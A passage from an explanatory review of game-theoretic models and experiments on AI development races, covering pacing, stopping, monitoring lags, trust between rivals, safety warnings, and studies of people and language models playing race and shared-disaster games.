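Perfect observation therefore ends the race, but possibly very late. In one equilibrium of the second case, both firms advance to the upper limit, with a 78 percent chance of ruin along the way. Each firm cares only about its own profits, and for most of the race another step is worth the risk to it. A higher hazard lowers both limits, while a greater reward for being ahead raises the upper one. When that reward is very large, one firm may stop first and let the other continue, but the frontier still ends below the upper limit.

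### Keeping pace with safety

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't slow down, and once they stop they can't start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1, and determine a safety threshold, the highest capability that is free of danger.

Both firms know where this threshold is. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, even during a pause, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. Two firms at the threshold can avoid all danger by advancing together at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

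In the simplest version, the hazard is constant above the threshold. α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β measures how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one-half, so that racing is half a unit faster than pacing.

If both firms race instead of pacing, a firm's own extra speed adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the growth rate of its profit, and its rival's extra speed subtracts 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The net gain is (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5. Both firms are therefore better off racing together than pacing together if the hazard is below 0.5, and worse off if it is above.

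The calculation is different for a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress hurts the leader in either case, so the leader considers only the gain from its own extra speed, (1 − *g*)α = 1. It will slow down to stay at the safety threshold only if the hazard is above 1. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Stable outcomes | Reason |
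|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | A leader gains by holding back for a time, even if its rival races |

In the middle region, the firms have the same problem as players in an assurance game. Pacing can last there because a firm that speeds up gains no lead. Its rival sees the change and speeds up too, so both get the lower payoff from joint racing.

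These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that remember past conduct and could threaten, for example, to race forever after any breach. Such threats can't sustain permanent pacing when the hazard is below 0.5, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the payoff from joint racing, which is higher than the payoff from pacing.

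Memory allows other kinds of cooperation. In one equilibrium, two very patient firms take turns racing. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but their racing creates some danger, so the best outcome for the firms is not always safe.

Pacing is also harder to reach if the frontier is already above the safety threshold, as many people believe it is in AI. The firms would then have to pause until safety caught up, giving up growth while still exposed to danger. Suppose the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's examples. If that represents 10 percent a year, a unit is 30 years, and a hazard of 0.75 per unit is 2.5 percent a year. Two firms that are level would then accept a pause of up to about two and a half years, but both would race on if safety needed longer to catch up. Doubling the hazard to 5 percent a year would raise the limit to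 nearly seven years.

### What faster safety progress can do

When safety improves faster, a firm gives up less growth by pacing instead of racing, so both cutoffs fall. With a hazard of 0.75, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium once *g* exceeds 0.625. As *g* approaches 1, the cutoffs approach zero, so even a slight constant hazard would rule out permanent racing.

That depends on the danger jumping to its full level as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. Suppose the danger instead grows steadily with the frontier's distance past the threshold. If safety is improving almost as fast as the firms can race, racing firms pull away from the threshold slowly, so the danger also builds slowly. Faster safety progress then reduces both the gain from racing and the danger, and the racing equilibrium can survive.

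With a discount rate of 3, the cutoffs for a constant hazard and for one that grows steadily are approximately:

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Cutoffs for a constant hazard | Cutoffs for the hazard added by each unit above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.9 and 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2.2 and 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 2 and 4 |

If each unit above the threshold adds 3 to the hazard, both equilibria exist at every speed in the table. Safety research makes pacing easier to sustain under either assumption. But if the danger grows gradually, firms that expect each other to race may keep racing no matter how fast that research advances.

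### Why an unknown threshold does less harm here

Uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* also face an unknown threshold, but they stop. One reason is that a firm's decision to stop changes what its rival does. In the experiments, ten players contributed at the same time, so nobody could respond to a player who held back.

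Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has a constant hazard that is twice the gain from a further step. A firm's payoffs, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time, are:

| | Rival stops for good | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Race forever | 1.67 | 1.18 |

If the firms had to choose once, without seeing each other's choice, racing forever would be an equilibrium. Each firm would be afraid to stop because it would get only 0.74 if its rival raced on. But if the rival can see the firm stop, it will stop too, since it gets 10 by stopping and 1.67 by racing on. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping first.

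The argument is simplest with two firms, because only one has to respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh note that it extends to more firms. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, and the last one stops because all its rivals have stopped. However, the first firm to stop must rely on every other firm to notice and to reason correctly.

Seeing a rival stop helps only if the firm that sees it has its own interest in stopping. Before the frontier reaches the upper limit, a firm may keep racing after its rival stops, because the next step is still worth more to it than the risk. Players in the climate games with a wide range of possible thresholds were in a similar position throughout, since each unit of restraint cost them more than it returned. That may be why Hurlstone's groups, who saw each other's contributions after every round, still gave much less than full safety required.

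Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that the firms know, and agree on, how the hazard changes with capability. Nobody knows this about frontier AI. In the experiments by Dannenberg and colleagues, groups that didn't know the odds did worse than groups that did, so the models probably understate how hard it is to stop. They also assume that each firm sees what its rival is doing and trusts it to act rationally. The race can continue if a firm learns of its rival's actions late, is unsure what they are, or doubts that the rival is rational.

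### Where the two lines of work part

Tan's result also holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model if one firm is certain to race forever. A second firm that is level with it then races too, however high the hazard. But Fudenberg and Koh require each firm's plan to be in its interest in every possible situation, including those in which it is ahead. In their worked case, a leader facing a hazard above 1 would do better to hold back for a while. A plan to race forever is then not credible, so a firm has no reason to treat its rival's racing as certain. Tan's model has no such test, because the rival's deployment is built into the follower's payoff.

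The models also differ in what a lead is worth. In Tan's example, the first deployment ends the game and the follower gets nothing, so any response comes too late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, no firm ever wins outright, profits depend on relative capability, and a firm that has fallen behind can catch up whenever the leader slows down. If a short lead in AI brought permanent dominance, the threat to speed up in response to a rival would deter much less than it does in that model.

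Each model may describe a different stage of the same race. Tan expects that reliable verification could keep rivals from rushing while neither is close to AGI, because a leader that knows its rival can't deploy soon has time for safety work. Near the end, the same information could start a sprint, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might release an unsafe system first. Developers who foresee that sprint have a reason to build a lead early, which would undermine pacing well before anyone is ready to deploy. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never face this problem because their race has no final step. The case for pacing among real developers is therefore strongest if AI progress has no decisive last step, or if they can agree beforehand how to share what the winner would gain.

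## Monitoring, trust and warnings between rivals

In the basic models of pacing and stopping, each firm sees at once when its rival speeds up or stops. Real AI developers can't, because a company's most capable model is often one that only its own staff have used, and a state may hide its work altogether. The monitoring lag, the time between a rival's action and others seeing it, gives a cheater a chance to get ahead.

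### A hidden head start

Fudenberg and Koh add this problem to their analysis in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by assuming that each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it. The firm's rival learns of the model only on deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create danger.

Suppose two firms are pacing, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing until it finds out, after a lag *L*. The rival then races too, but both firms now advance at full speed, so the rival never catches up. If full speed is 1 and safety advances at speed *g*, the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* for the rest of the race.

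How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the hazard rate. In the earlier example, where safety advances at half the speed of racing and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, there are three cases:

- Below 0.5, pacing still can't last, whatever the lag.
- Between 0.5 and 1, pacing can last if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum.
- Above 1, pacing can last at any lag, because cheating isn't worth the danger even if the rival never finds out.

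Take a hazard of 0.75. Pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each firm, as a multiple of its current profit. The value of a cheater's profits shrinks at a rate of 2.25 before its rival finds out, after allowing for discounting, the hazard, the cheater's own growth and the rival's progress. Once the rival races, the rate is 2.75. The cheater's payoff is therefore

(1 − e^(−2.25*L*))/2.25 + e^(−2.25*L*)/2.75.

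The first term covers the time before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows. With no lag the total is 0.36, so cheating doesn't pay. The total reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.27, which is the longest that pacing can survive. If a unit of time is again 30 years, the maximum lags are:

| Hazard per unit | Hazard per year | Maximum lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 2.6 years |
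| 0.75 | 2.5% | 8 years |
| 0.9 | 3% | 18 years |

These lags are long because capability adds little to profit in the example. A firm that raced while its rival stood still would raise its profit by only about 7 percent a year. If racing instead nearly tripled the firm's profit each year, and a racing rival would cancel 95 percent of that growth, the same formula would give a maximum lag of about seven months. This assumes a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 5 percent a year.

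Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment. They suggest embedding an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, in each firm to track its internal models. An evaluator would shorten the lag, but it couldn't make pacing last when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. It also wouldn't guarantee pacing above that cutoff, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

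The assumption that internal models do nothing until deployment is doubtful for AI. A firm can use a hidden model to speed up its own research, so its lead could grow during the lag and keep growing afterwards. Pacing would then hold only if the lag were shorter. But an internal model might cause a disaster before it earned the firm anything, which would make cheating less attractive.

### The wish to stop second

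In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin*, firms can only race or stop for good, and news that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet.

In the earlier example with a constant hazard, a firm gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever and 0.74 if it stops but its rival does not. If the unit of time is a year, firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and a race ends in disaster after one year on average.

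If the firms in this example know each other to be rational, racing forever stops being an equilibrium once the news takes less than 15 years to arrive on average. With an average delay of 15 years, the news has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving before a disaster, but the payoff from joint stopping is so much higher that this chance makes stopping as good as racing.

Each firm would prefer its rival to stop first. The firm that stops first loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and both remain in danger until the rival learns of the stop. If that news takes two years on average to arrive, the firm that stops first can expect a payoff of 3.24, while the rival that races on until it hears can expect 5.45. Both firms may therefore keep racing, although each would get 10 if they stopped together.

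Faster monitoring reduces the advantage of holding out, because the second firm has less time to gain on the first, but it doesn't reduce the harm from both firms continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once monitoring is fast enough, the frontier passes the upper limit on average by no more than an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

### Trust in the rival's rationality

A rival might also be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a government that puts victory above survival, or a company that denies any danger, would behave the same way. Each firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

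Suppose two firms agree to stop at the same moment, and the average delay is two years. If the rival is rational and keeps the agreement, a firm's payoff is 10 if it stops and 5.45 if it races on until it has confirmation, a gain of 4.55 from stopping. If the rival is crazy, stopping reduces the firm's payoff by 0.44, from 1.18 to 0.74. Stopping is the better choice for a firm that thinks there is at least an 8.7 percent chance that its rival is rational.

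Without an agreed moment, a firm that stops first must rely on its rival to follow once the news arrives. Stopping then gains it only 2.07 if the rival is rational, and it needs to be 17.4 percent sure. These two figures mark the boundaries of three zones:

- With low trust, below 8.7 percent, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
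- With high trust, above 17.4 percent, endless racing becomes unlikely. If each firm is 50 percent sure of the other, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

Faster news moves the boundaries in opposite directions. It makes stopping first less risky, but it also makes waiting for confirmation cheaper, so a firm needs more trust to stop at the agreed moment without it:

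| Average delay | Trust needed to stop at an agreed moment | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

As transparency increases, early stopping can disappear and then return. If two firms are each 8.3 percent sure of the other and news takes four years to arrive, they can keep an agreement to stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If news takes one or two years, each would rather wait for proof and neither is willing to stop first, so they race until disaster. If news takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

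In the example, this trap affects only firms whose trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below about 5 percent, even instant news can't make a firm stop first. These figures are low because racing is extremely dangerous here, while stopping is completely safe if the rival stops too. With a smaller hazard, firms would need more trust. Yoder and Haynes's players also cooperated less than theory predicted, so real rivals might need even more.

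The results depend on stops being permanent. If a firm could restart, its rival would have to keep monitoring it even after learning that it had stopped. The results also depend on the danger ending when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems remained dangerous, a higher background risk could prolong the race, because firms would have less future profit to protect.

### Knowing how close the rival is

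Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study news of how capable a rival is, rather than news that it has stopped. They add luck to a two-state version of *Racing to the Precipice*, so the state with the better performance (its capability minus its safety) usually wins instead of always winning.

How often the state with the higher performance wins depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology builds directly on an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress.

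When revealing capabilities shows that states are far apart, they compete less because the laggard is unlikely to win. They cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. With enmity at 0.9 and *m* high enough that performance alone decides the race, a leader that is 0.9 ahead in capability chooses full safety, while one that is 0.09 ahead chooses 10 percent.

Luck weakens the second effect. If two states know they are equally capable, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), capped at 1, which is full safety. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero when *m* is 2, 44 percent when *m* is 4, and 89 percent when *m* is 20.

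Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state with low capability will skimp on safety for fear of being behind. As luck becomes more important, this danger falls more slowly than the danger of a close race. In the paper's main example, averaged over all possible gaps between the states, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Letting a state learn only its own capability never makes the race safer than if neither state knew anything.

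Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet boasts encouraged this belief. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Openness might have prevented that buildup. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race in space and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. These cases fit the model, but a few chosen examples can't show how often each effect occurs.

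Developers could also share the discoveries that make AI more capable, not just reveal how capable their systems are. In Gan's model, if every company published such findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. This requires complete and immediate publication, which a company with a valuable discovery would have a strong reason to avoid.

### Warnings that look like manipulation

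A developer that discovers a danger might hope to persuade its rivals to slow down, but they may suspect it of exaggerating to hold them back. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this problem in a model of two AI labs, each with a private system that warns it of danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

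The paper finds that labs may fall into a trap in which they set the level of risk that would make them act too high, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together. The paper also finds that a lab can damage trust by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning seem more severe.

An alarming test result is weaker evidence when the lab chooses which results to publish. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result 80 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. If the lab ran only one test, an alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to 63 percent. But if the rival assumes the lab ran five independent tests and would publish any alarming result, the estimate should rise only to 39 percent, because even a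 safe system would produce at least one alarming result two-thirds of the time.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself. That favours sharing complete test results and methods over a summary of the worst findings. It also suggests that a leader may find it hardest to convince others of dangers that only its own most advanced systems can reveal.

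A competitor may interpret a warning as marketing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026) reports in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's Sam Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

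### Warnings that reveal progress

A rival may also believe a warning and speed up because of it. In Ding's model, a lab can publish verified evidence of a danger, which helps others protect themselves. But advanced systems are more likely to be dangerous, so the warning is also a sign the lab is ahead.

In Ding's numerical example, a rival that accelerates gains 10 if the lab has made an important advance and nothing otherwise. It loses 3 either way, and another 3 if the danger is real. Before any warning, the rival expects a net loss of 1.4 from accelerating. If it learned of the danger from a compulsory report, it would think the lab 70 percent likely to have made the advance and would expect a net gain of 1, because the higher chance of an advance would outweigh the danger.

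When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs withhold them more often, because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. Outside rewards for publishing bring more warnings but also make the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. A warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates raises it by 4, so large rewards can do more harm than good:

| Arrangement | Public warnings that make the rival accelerate | Change in the overall chance of an accident, in percentage points |
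|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no reward | 11% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, moderate reward | 61% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, large reward | 100% | +0.08 |
| Moderate reward, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.16 |

The changes are small partly because labs find a danger in only a fifth of evaluations and usually keep it to themselves. Reports made through the confidential channel go to those who can reduce the danger but not to the rival. Although its reports reach fewer defenders, the channel works well here because advanced labs can use it without revealing their progress.

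In the model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if labs get no outside reward for issuing them. If a lab suffers from accidents itself and has to pay to issue a warning, it will warn only if it expects the benefit to outweigh the harm from a faster rival. This reasoning fails if a lab gains publicity from its warnings or doesn't bear the harm that a faster race does to others.

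There is some evidence that developers respond to news of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours included no warning of danger, so the example supports only part of the argument.

A small disaster would be a more convincing warning than any report. But in Tan's model, a greater fear of disaster does little to slow the race and can even speed it up, so Tan disagrees with people who expect a small disaster to bring about cooperation. If joint waiting is still possible, the same fear makes it easier to sustain. A disaster early in the race could therefore help more than one that occurs when a rival is about to deploy.

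### Choosing what to reveal

More information about a rival can either support restraint or undermine it, depending on what the information is and what each side can do with it:

| Information | When it helps | When it can hurt | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival has stopped | The news is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile | Trust is low, and faster news tempts firms to wait for proof | Stopping is permanent and ends the danger |
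| A rival's internal progress | Firms are pacing, and the hazard is between the two cutoffs | It doesn't hurt in Fudenberg and Koh's model | Internal models have no effect before deployment |
| How capable each rival is | Rivals are far apart, or luck matters a great deal | Rivals are close, and a small lead decides the race | States choose their level of safety once and can't pause |
| Evidence of danger | Rivals can check it, or defenders can act on it | It looks selective, or it reveals that the sender is ahead | The sender can't fake evidence in Ding's model, but can select it in the early-warning model |

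Emery-Xu and colleagues find openness most dangerous when rivals are level with each other, as two pacing firms are. In their model, states choose a level of safety once, so neither can respond if the other cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because their firms can respond, and seeing each other's progress makes the threat of a response effective. Openness about capabilities is therefore safer once rivals have agreed on a pace and have a way to react to a breach.

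An evaluator inside each firm could limit the harm by reporting whether the firm is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how capable its models are. It could also send evidence of danger confidentially to those who need to act on it. Rivals would have to trust reports they couldn't check, so the evaluator would need to apply the same tests in every firm and have no stake in who wins. The evaluator would also know more about the race than any competitor, and a leak could start the sprint that confidentiality was meant to prevent.

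## Experiments on AI races with people and language models

Theories about AI races usually assume rational players, and the experiments on shared disasters described so far did not include a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people into one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each person to run a company competing for technological supremacy.

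In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk.

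### How people played

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

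At a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose it 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in how often the two groups chose it is not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other traits.

The main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after these null results. They cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The coefficients below are changes in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, so a positive number means that Unsafe was more likely:

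| Factor | Main exploratory analysis | Analysis that gives each pair its own average |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

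In the first analysis, a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option chose Unsafe 65 percent of the time after the opponent had chosen it. The figure is 57 percent in the second analysis, which the researchers had planned in advance. Some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, which may explain part of the apparent imitation.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis that estimates a single effect for race position finds an effect close to zero. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations don't show that one choice caused the next.

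### The game they were playing

Each round is a deadlock, but over a whole race the risk of a setback can change the game. These are the expected totals for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 59 | 5.4 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
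| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Assurance game |

The race is a deadlock when the maximum risk is below about 13 percent and a prisoner's dilemma when it is between about 13 and 51 percent. The experiment did not test any values in the second range.

With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player in the assurance games who had to pick one policy for the whole race should choose Safe if at least 68 percent sure that the opponent will too. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough. People played almost identically at the two risk levels. They may have paid little attention to the risk, but they also had better options than a fixed policy. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, play Safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries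 a 10 percent risk and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

The experiment's main limitation as a model of frontier AI is that a setback hits only a winner who took the risk, so a player who loses to a reckless rival is safe. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then matches the opponent finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units on average. A player who chooses Unsafe from the start ties and keeps an average of only 6.8.

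If a single setback ruined both players, finishing behind would be worth only 1.7, and choosing Unsafe from the start would be the better reply. Tan makes the same point about a rival who is certain to deploy. The experiment is therefore evidence of competitive momentum, in which one player's recklessness encourages the other's, but it can't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain the players.

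### The missing experiment

Testing that would require a race in which the leader wins a prize, but everyone is ruined if anyone crosses a threshold whose location is unknown. No published experiment appears to have combined these features.

In a simple version, two players could start with £20 each. In every round, each player stays put or moves forward one step, and each step earns £1. Whoever is ahead at the end wins another £20, which the players share if they are level. A line is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 steps from the start, and if either player crosses it, both lose everything. After ten rounds, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

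Suppose the players are level at step 5, the last step that is certainly safe. If both stop there, each ends with £35. A player who secretly takes one more step has a 90 percent chance of ending with £46, worth £41.40 on average, so the secret step is worth more than stopping. If the opponent can see the step, they will catch up in the next round, which adds no danger because the leader has already taken the same step. The leader then wins the whole prize only if the race ends before the opponent catches up, so the extra step is worth £34.20 on average, less than stopping.

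The same calculation gives the first point at which two level players could both stop without either gaining by moving ahead:

| Version | First stable stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| No prize | Step 5 | 0% |
| £20 prize, visible moves | Step 5 | 0% |
| £20 prize, hidden moves | Step 11 | 60% |
| £20 prize, hidden moves, players start with £60 | Step 7 | 20% |
| £20 prize, hidden moves, line known to be at step 10 | Step 10 | 0% |

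Comparing the first and third versions would show how much of the danger comes from the prize. In Gan's model of three companies, removing the contest before changing anything else eliminates more than 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit. The figure is 69 percent if full speed is less dangerous.

Starting the players with £60 instead of £20 would test whether a larger disaster restrains anyone. It should make no difference to players who are sure their opponent will keep moving, as Tan argues, but it should matter to those who think the opponent might stop.

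Visible moves make restraint possible but don't guarantee it, because a player whose opponent will move anyway adds no danger by moving too. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that racing and pacing can both last at intermediate hazards, pairs playing under identical rules should split into some that race and some that hold back, and an average across pairs would hide this split. The experiment would also need many more groups than the ten per version common in the climate games. It would take about 60 pairs per version to reliably detect a rise from 50 to 75 percent in the share of pairs that avoid disaster.

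In the closest existing study, *Collective Action within an Environment of Unknown Unknowns*, Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues had groups of five students play Port of Mars, a game about a settlement on Mars. Each round, every player divides ten blocks of time between maintaining the settlement's shared health and earning points for themselves. Health starts at 100 and falls by 25 a round, and each block spent on it restores 1, so ordinary upkeep takes half of the group's time. Unexpected events can do further damage, and they happen more often when health is low. If health reaches zero, everybody dies and nobody wins. Otherwise the player with the most points wins.

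The players were competing in a tournament with a $1,000 prize, so they had a reason to get ahead. Groups were more likely to survive if their members cared more about others' rewards and talked more. In an earlier pilot, Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao (2020) found that most groups kept the settlement alive. This is encouraging, because people competing for a prize still contributed to avoiding a shared disaster. But all the data came from a tournament, so we can't tell how much more the players would have contributed without one. One player's extra work could also make up for another's neglect, but one developer's extra restraint can't make up for another's lack of it if any developer can cross the threshold alone.

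### Language models in the same race

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) notes that experiments with people are expensive and often too small, and proposes using language models as players of Port of Mars. Researchers have already tried this with the AI race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had copies of the same model race each other under the original rules.

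Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The "extreme policies" in the paper's subtitle refers to each model keeping to a narrow range of behaviour, whether safe or unsafe. An algorithm sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5-nano played 95 percent of its races in three mostly safe patterns.

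An average can also hide how a model responds to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, but almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its choices changed much more with the risk than people's did.

When Pham and colleagues made a small change to the models' instructions, describing a company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe play. The contrast suggests that the models were following an instruction, but it gives little evidence about whether they have their own attitudes to risk.

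The models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but the paper gives no equivalent scores for them.

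Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players. In every race, taking a risk could harm only the player who took it.

### Language models facing a shared disaster

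In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues gave language models a shared disaster without a race. Five models played 3,950 games under Milinski's rules, where an equal share of the target is 20 units, at risks of loss from zero to 100 percent. When copies of one model filled all six seats, most models gave nearly the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four of the five gave even when the risk was zero and contributing was a pure waste:

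| Model | Average given at zero risk | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters | Games that reached the target, across all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Success in this game is weak evidence that a model takes the risk into account. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly an equal share whatever the risk. Several models could correctly identify the choice with the higher expected payoff at a given risk, yet they contributed the same amount whichever choice that was. Extreme caution could explain this at any positive risk, but it can't explain contributing when the risk is zero.

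Qwen3-235B usually failed because it gave an equal share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but groups with five copies of it and one of Qwen3-235B did so in only 11 of 30 games. When a group contributes exactly enough, one unreliable member can make it miss the target, even in a common fund where the others could have made up the difference.

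### Safety dilemmas described in words

Real decisions about AI don't come with a table of payoffs. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, each based on a standard game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

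Two copies of a model reached the best joint outcome in 61 percent of scenarios on average, with large differences between games and models:

| Game | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | Claude Opus 4.5, 98% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% | Qwen3 8B, 36% |

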